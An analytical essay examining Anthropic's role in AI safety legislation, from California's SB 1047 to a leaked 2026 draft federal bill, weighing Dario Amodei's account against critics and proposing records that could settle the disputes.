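Critics of Anthropic see a company with a reputation for safety that persuaded a legislator to weaken a strong bill and then barely supported the result. In his reply on X in early December 2026, which 凤凰网 published in full in Chinese, Amodei gave a different account. He wrote that the original bill never had any chance of becoming law. In his view, Newsom was almost certain to veto it unless at least one large AI company was neutral or better, and the large companies hated it far more than they hated most legislation. (He did not count Anthropic, which had about 500 employees, as large.)

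Amodei says he spent many hours a day on the bill for several weeks. He talked to other companies about their concerns, wrote several alternative structures for the bill and drafted most of the letter that asked for amendments. He tried to get the industry to soften its opposition and thinks he almost succeeded, but the other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. Anthropic was unwilling to weaken the bill further because it would no longer have considered it worth supporting. Amodei also says that he phoned Newsom to repeat the company's support, and that an investor made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

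The critics and Amodei could both be right. Wiener's amendments weakened the bill, but California lost little if the stronger text was bound to fail. Suppose supporters valued the original at 100 and the amended bill at 70. If the original had a 20 per cent chance of becoming law, the amendments were worthwhile only if they raised that chance above about 29 per cent. If the original had no chance, any increase would have made the amendments worthwhile.

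The veto is good evidence for Amodei's claim about the original bill, since a governor who rejected the milder version would very likely not have signed the stricter one. But the veto also counts against his strategy, because the amendments were supposed to save the bill and did not.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto had little to do with Anthropic's amendments, which mainly concerned enforcement and oversight. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. The amendments may therefore have been a large concession that didn't address his objections, though those objections may have been a pretext for doing what the companies wanted.

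Other events in August 2024 also fit Amodei's account only partly. The state Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1 in May, so the main obstacle was the governor. OpenAI opposed the bill in the same week that Anthropic cautiously supported it, which fits Amodei's description of an industry that would not soften. But a few days later Elon Musk, the owner of the AI developer xAI, said that California should probably pass it. If xAI counts as a large AI company, the bill met Amodei's condition and Newsom vetoed it anyway. Amodei said only that a neutral company was necessary, so the veto doesn't refute him, but it suggests that winning one over would not have been enough.

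Several records would tell us more:

- Newsom's staff may have analysed the bill before the August amendments. A memo recommending a veto whatever Wiener changed would nearly prove that the original was doomed. A memo listing changes that would have won a signature would show whether Anthropic had asked for the right ones.
- Wiener's drafting files would show who requested each change and when. Start-ups, investors, universities and other legislators were also pressing him, and he might have dropped the new agency without Anthropic's letter.
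- Letters between Anthropic and the other developers would show how close they came to neutrality, for which Amodei's recollection is so far the main evidence.

A bill that is bound to fail can still influence later ones. If Wiener had sent Newsom the original version and Newsom had vetoed it, advocates might have started the next year's negotiations from a stricter text. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Wiener instead based SB 53 on the recommendations of a group formed after the veto. In his December reply, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft, which was one of the sources for SB 53, and that Wiener had to compromise so that another large company would at least stay neutral. If that draft exists, Anthropic could publish it as direct evidence of whether the company was making the text stronger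 or weaker.

Amodei also thinks that the advocates, by pushing too strong a bill and turning it into a partisan fight on social media, unintentionally helped create the anti-regulation coalition that shaped AI policy in 2025 and 2026. But any binding rule that cost AI investors money might have provoked such a coalition. To support Amodei's claim, researchers would need to find that the coalition's funders became active because of SB 1047 in particular, and that they would not have done so over a milder bill.

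### From the June framework to a draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic published the Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for federal safety legislation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, it would let governments block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research and development spending. Anthropic would be one of the few companies affected.

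Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted state laws to stay in place unless Congress passed legislation at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. It also quotes Anthropic's call to go "beyond transparency" to binding regulation.

Amodei published his first essay on slowing AI down, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, early that autumn. As he recalls in the sequel, it proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the access that employees have, democratic governments would work with the industry to control the pace of development, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

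By then the company was also showing congressional offices a draft bill, which Cimino described as the June framework translated into legislative language. Amodei later wrote that some offices had asked for such a text and that he had told his team to go ahead because he wanted to show that Anthropic was serious about its framework. The draft did not include the new ideas about pace. Mowshowitz quotes Cimino as saying that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language.

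### What the draft said

*Politico* published the draft on 16 October. Stanciuc reports that the draft would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government probably could not have blocked a model that persuaded thousands of people to give up $10 billion in savings. It might also have been unable to block a model that was likely to help somebody build a biological weapon in two years, because a court might not consider that risk imminent.

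The table compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July.

| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | They register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Government-licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
| Updating the rules | The Commerce Department can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models | An Under Secretary sets minimum requirements and reviews them every year |
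| Stopping a model | The Commerce Department has to persuade a federal court | The Secretary of Commerce can issue a temporary order |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides those on the same three subjects, but without the ban on suspending a model |
| Company security, escaped models and automated AI research | Stronger | Weaker |

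The draft barred developers from making an evaluator's payment depend on the result, and it required evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But developers could still choose their evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, argued that without licensing, evaluators would compete to sell the cheapest and least troublesome audits. A ban on paying for a favourable verdict doesn't solve this problem, because an evaluator who is honest about each result can still lose customers by asking for too much information.

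In deciding whether to stop a model, the court would have ruled on every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. Calvin objected, Hashim reports, that the judge had to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but did not have to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft also barred other federal agencies from suspending a model, and state courts and legislatures could not do so on catastrophic-risk grounds. Calvin therefore concluded that stopping a dangerous model would probably be harder under the draft than under existing law.

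Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, objected to overriding state laws with fixed federal rules. She argued that if Congress is going to displace many state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can change over time. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year earlier, it wrote that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology developed, but its own draft gave them no such power over evaluators or safety standards.

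### Anthropic's answers

Cimino conceded most on state laws. He said the override should be narrow and that the company would rewrite the language to match its framework. He also said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He pointed out that the draft left state laws on whistleblowers, child protection and liability in place. He noted that some members of Congress would not support a bill unless it limited regulation somewhere, which implies that Anthropic included the override partly to win votes.

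He defended the damage thresholds more briefly, saying that the company had copied them from California law but that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz replied that the thresholds had always been a compromise between people worried about AI and an industry that wanted higher ones, and that the balance of power had since changed. A threshold that was the best advocates could get in 2025 might therefore be too weak an opening request in late 2026. This resembles the ceiling effect, except that Anthropic copied the standard from a law rather than a voluntary commitment.

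Cimino conceded less on blocking models. He said that the power to stop one was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but that the standard for using it should not be so high that the government never did. He compared the court procedure to how the law handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI, unlike those ordinary dangers, may be impossible to undo. He added that even workplace-safety law lets the government get a temporary court order without giving notice first. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down immediately and argue in court afterwards. He also pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the company might be the government's only source of information from inside it.

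In December, Amodei gave a more general defence of the court requirement. He argued that agencies with unlimited power over releases often follow no disciplined process and may approve things too easily, while agencies that have to justify themselves to a court tend to be more rigorous. On this view, the court requirement can make regulation stricter even though it sounds lenient.

Having to satisfy a court may make an agency's work more rigorous, but it can also make the agency give up, as happened with asbestos in the United States. In 1989, the Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos. Two years later, a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option. The agency completed no comparable ban on an existing chemical before Congress changed the law in 2016. The draft told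 judges to weigh the harm to the developer, which could have had a similar effect. Amodei's argument would be more persuasive if the draft had also told them to weigh the harm of doing nothing.

The court requirement could stem from Anthropic's fear of arbitrary government action rather than a general wish to avoid regulation. In June 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Hashim interprets the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after a capricious executive branch had targeted it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could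 enforce rules against everyone.

But people with no model to protect saw the same problem. LawAI, where Bullock works, called the lack of due process for the affected company serious and urged legislation to fix it as soon as possible. So wanting legal protection is weak evidence of bad faith. The FRONTIER Act shows that Congress can provide some protection without making officials go to court first, because orders to stop a model under the act expire after a fixed period.

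Amodei took responsibility for the draft but said he had not read it. He said it was never a serious attempt to get a bill passed. If it had been, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it with legislators in Washington, as he had spent weeks working on SB 1047. He thinks the company should not have made the text look like a complete bill, and that the override of state laws was too broad. The way the text was presented matters more for the mechanism described here, because an office that receives what looks like a complete bill can reasonably take it for everything the company wants, even if the company meant it as one part of a longer list. Cimino's explanation that the draft left out things Anthropic would like to see in law became public only after the leak.

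### Looking for the draft's influence in Congress

If the draft weakened federal legislation, we would expect some office to have copied its wording, used it to argue against a stronger bill, or moved the FRONTIER Act toward it. There is no public sign that any did.

The wording would be the easiest of these to check. Researchers could compare the draft with every federal AI bill written since September and look for shared phrases that appear nowhere else. They would have to exclude anything the draft itself had borrowed. For example, a bill with thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people might have taken them directly from California. A clause requiring a court to decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department and its evaluators would be much more distinctive.

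On the evidence so far, the FRONTIER Act moved away from the draft, since the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. If the draft affected how the Act treats state laws, its effect was either too weak to stop this change or came from provoking people into demanding the opposite.

A fair search would also look for the draft's stronger provisions. If Trahan's staff improved the Act's rules on company security, escaped models or automated AI research after reading Anthropic's text, the company strengthened the bill on those points. The dated drafts a critic would need could also show this.

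Anthropic's June framework is a more plausible influence on the original Act, because the company published it a month before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill. Both apply only to developers that spend heavily on AI, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* includes praise for tying the rules to research and development spending. But a spending threshold is an obvious way to exempt small companies. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* adds that the Act turned one part of the same sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into legislative text. If that draft had a spending threshold before Anthropic published its framework, the framework can't have been the threshold's source. Representative Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill between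 the two versions, so any change may have come from them instead.

The best evidence that Anthropic affected federal legislation concerns a different bill. In late October, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* summarised a report by the Washington outlet Punchbowl, whose sources said disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. The company wanted the bill to require public disclosure of the risks of AI systems and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to obtain injunctions against developers.

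If this is accurate, Anthropic was asking for a bill that was stricter on disclosure and weaker on enforcement, and it had enough influence to hold up three senior senators, including the majority leader. That would count against Leicht's suspicion that the company's support makes little difference, at least when the company withholds it. The episode also resembles the harmful version of the shortcut, because senators who wanted an AI safety bill may have found it hard to proceed over the objections of the developer best known for safety.

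The evidence is still weak, partly because anonymous sources often have an interest in choosing whom to blame. Everett and Gold reported that the talks had also stalled in September, when Cruz blamed disagreement between the parties, not a company. A reader might initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that Anthropic's objections delayed the bill. If such an anonymously sourced report would appear in 60 per cent of cases where they did and 15 per cent of cases where the senators were stuck for other reasons, reading it raises the estimate to 50 per cent.

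Successive versions of the Senate text would be far better evidence. Gold reported on 10 September that AI developers and advocacy groups were already giving Senate staff feedback on the text. Researchers would want to know whether the version sent out for comment included the enforcement power, which groups objected to that power, and whether it disappeared after Anthropic's objection in particular. If OpenAI and Google also objected to it, the outcome might have been the same without Anthropic. If they accepted it, Anthropic would have been the reason for the delay, which would give its critics their clearest case yet.

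### How advocates used the company's reputation

The reaction to the leak doesn't suggest that a safety brand silences critics. Advocates attacked the draft within hours, some of them angrily, and by 19 October Cimino had said that the draft's language on state laws was "not precise enough". Critics also had more to quote against Anthropic than they would have had against a company that had never made similar promises or warnings. Hashim contrasted the draft with Anthropic's promise to push for tough regulation even at its own expense, and with co-founder Jack Clark's warning that AI might be able to fully improve itself as early as 2027.

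Anthropic had said publicly that Congress should override state laws only with a rigorous federal standard, that regulators should be able to update the rules, and that governments should be able to block dangerous models. Critics, or anyone else with the draft, could check it against each of these positions. The company promised to revise the text to match its own framework, which shows that the first position had some effect.

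But the critics could apply these tests only because somebody had leaked the draft. Before 16 October, a few congressional offices had the text but the public did not. Staff who trusted the brand may have assumed that the draft matched the company's public positions, and the advocates best able to correct them had no chance to do so. A safety brand could therefore make a company more accountable for its public statements while also giving it more influence in private. Publishing drafts when they are sent to legislators would remove most of that difference.

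It is also hard to tell how much of the anger was due to the brand. Advocates might have reacted just as strongly to the same text from OpenAI or Google, because it would have overridden the state laws they had worked for. Researchers could give advocates and congressional staff identical summaries of a bill, attributed to different companies, and ask how strict it is and whether they would oppose it. Readers should judge the version attributed to Anthropic more harshly if the brand mainly raises expectations, and more leniently if it mainly reassures people. Advocates and staff may well differ, and the staff's reaction matters more for the claim that the company weakens bills.

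After the backlash, Anthropic and the groups that criticised it still agree on some issues and may still cooperate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic and Encode, where Calvin works, both supported the Massachusetts proposal, while OpenAI objected to its AI provisions and suggested something closer to the Illinois law. Encode seems to judge the company bill by bill. Legislators who did the same would be much less exposed to the modest-request problem than those who rely on the company's brand.

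The leak also cannot have prompted all the stricter proposals, because some Democrats did not wait for Anthropic to define what was reasonable. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two proposals announced on 7 October, nine days before *Politico* published the draft. One would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the other was a framework for catastrophic risks from the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

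The company's own requests became stricter after the leak. In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Developers have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Advanced models have to undergo testing and auditing.
3. Outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees.
4. Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people controlling the process.
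5. The government can slow the frontier down, including by blocking a model on safety grounds.

Some of this was under way before the leak. The first essay had already proposed evaluators inside companies and control over the pace of development, and Cimino said in October that the company was trying to turn such ideas into policy. The backlash is a more likely cause of the change on state laws. The October draft would have overridden many of them. Cimino then promised to rewrite the provision in response to criticism, and in December Amodei wrote that federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed. Outsiders are unlikely to see a much more direct link than Cimino's promise.

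Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would support state and federal bills, or propose amendments to them, largely according to how well they fit these five principles. He said the company might not draft legislative language again and might instead offer an informal framework that members of Congress could draw on as needed. That would avoid giving their offices another ready-made bill, but it would also leave critics less text to examine. Anthropic's proposed amendments will therefore be the most informative evidence, but critics can tell whether an amendment moves a bill closer to the principles or further away only if Anthropic publishes it.
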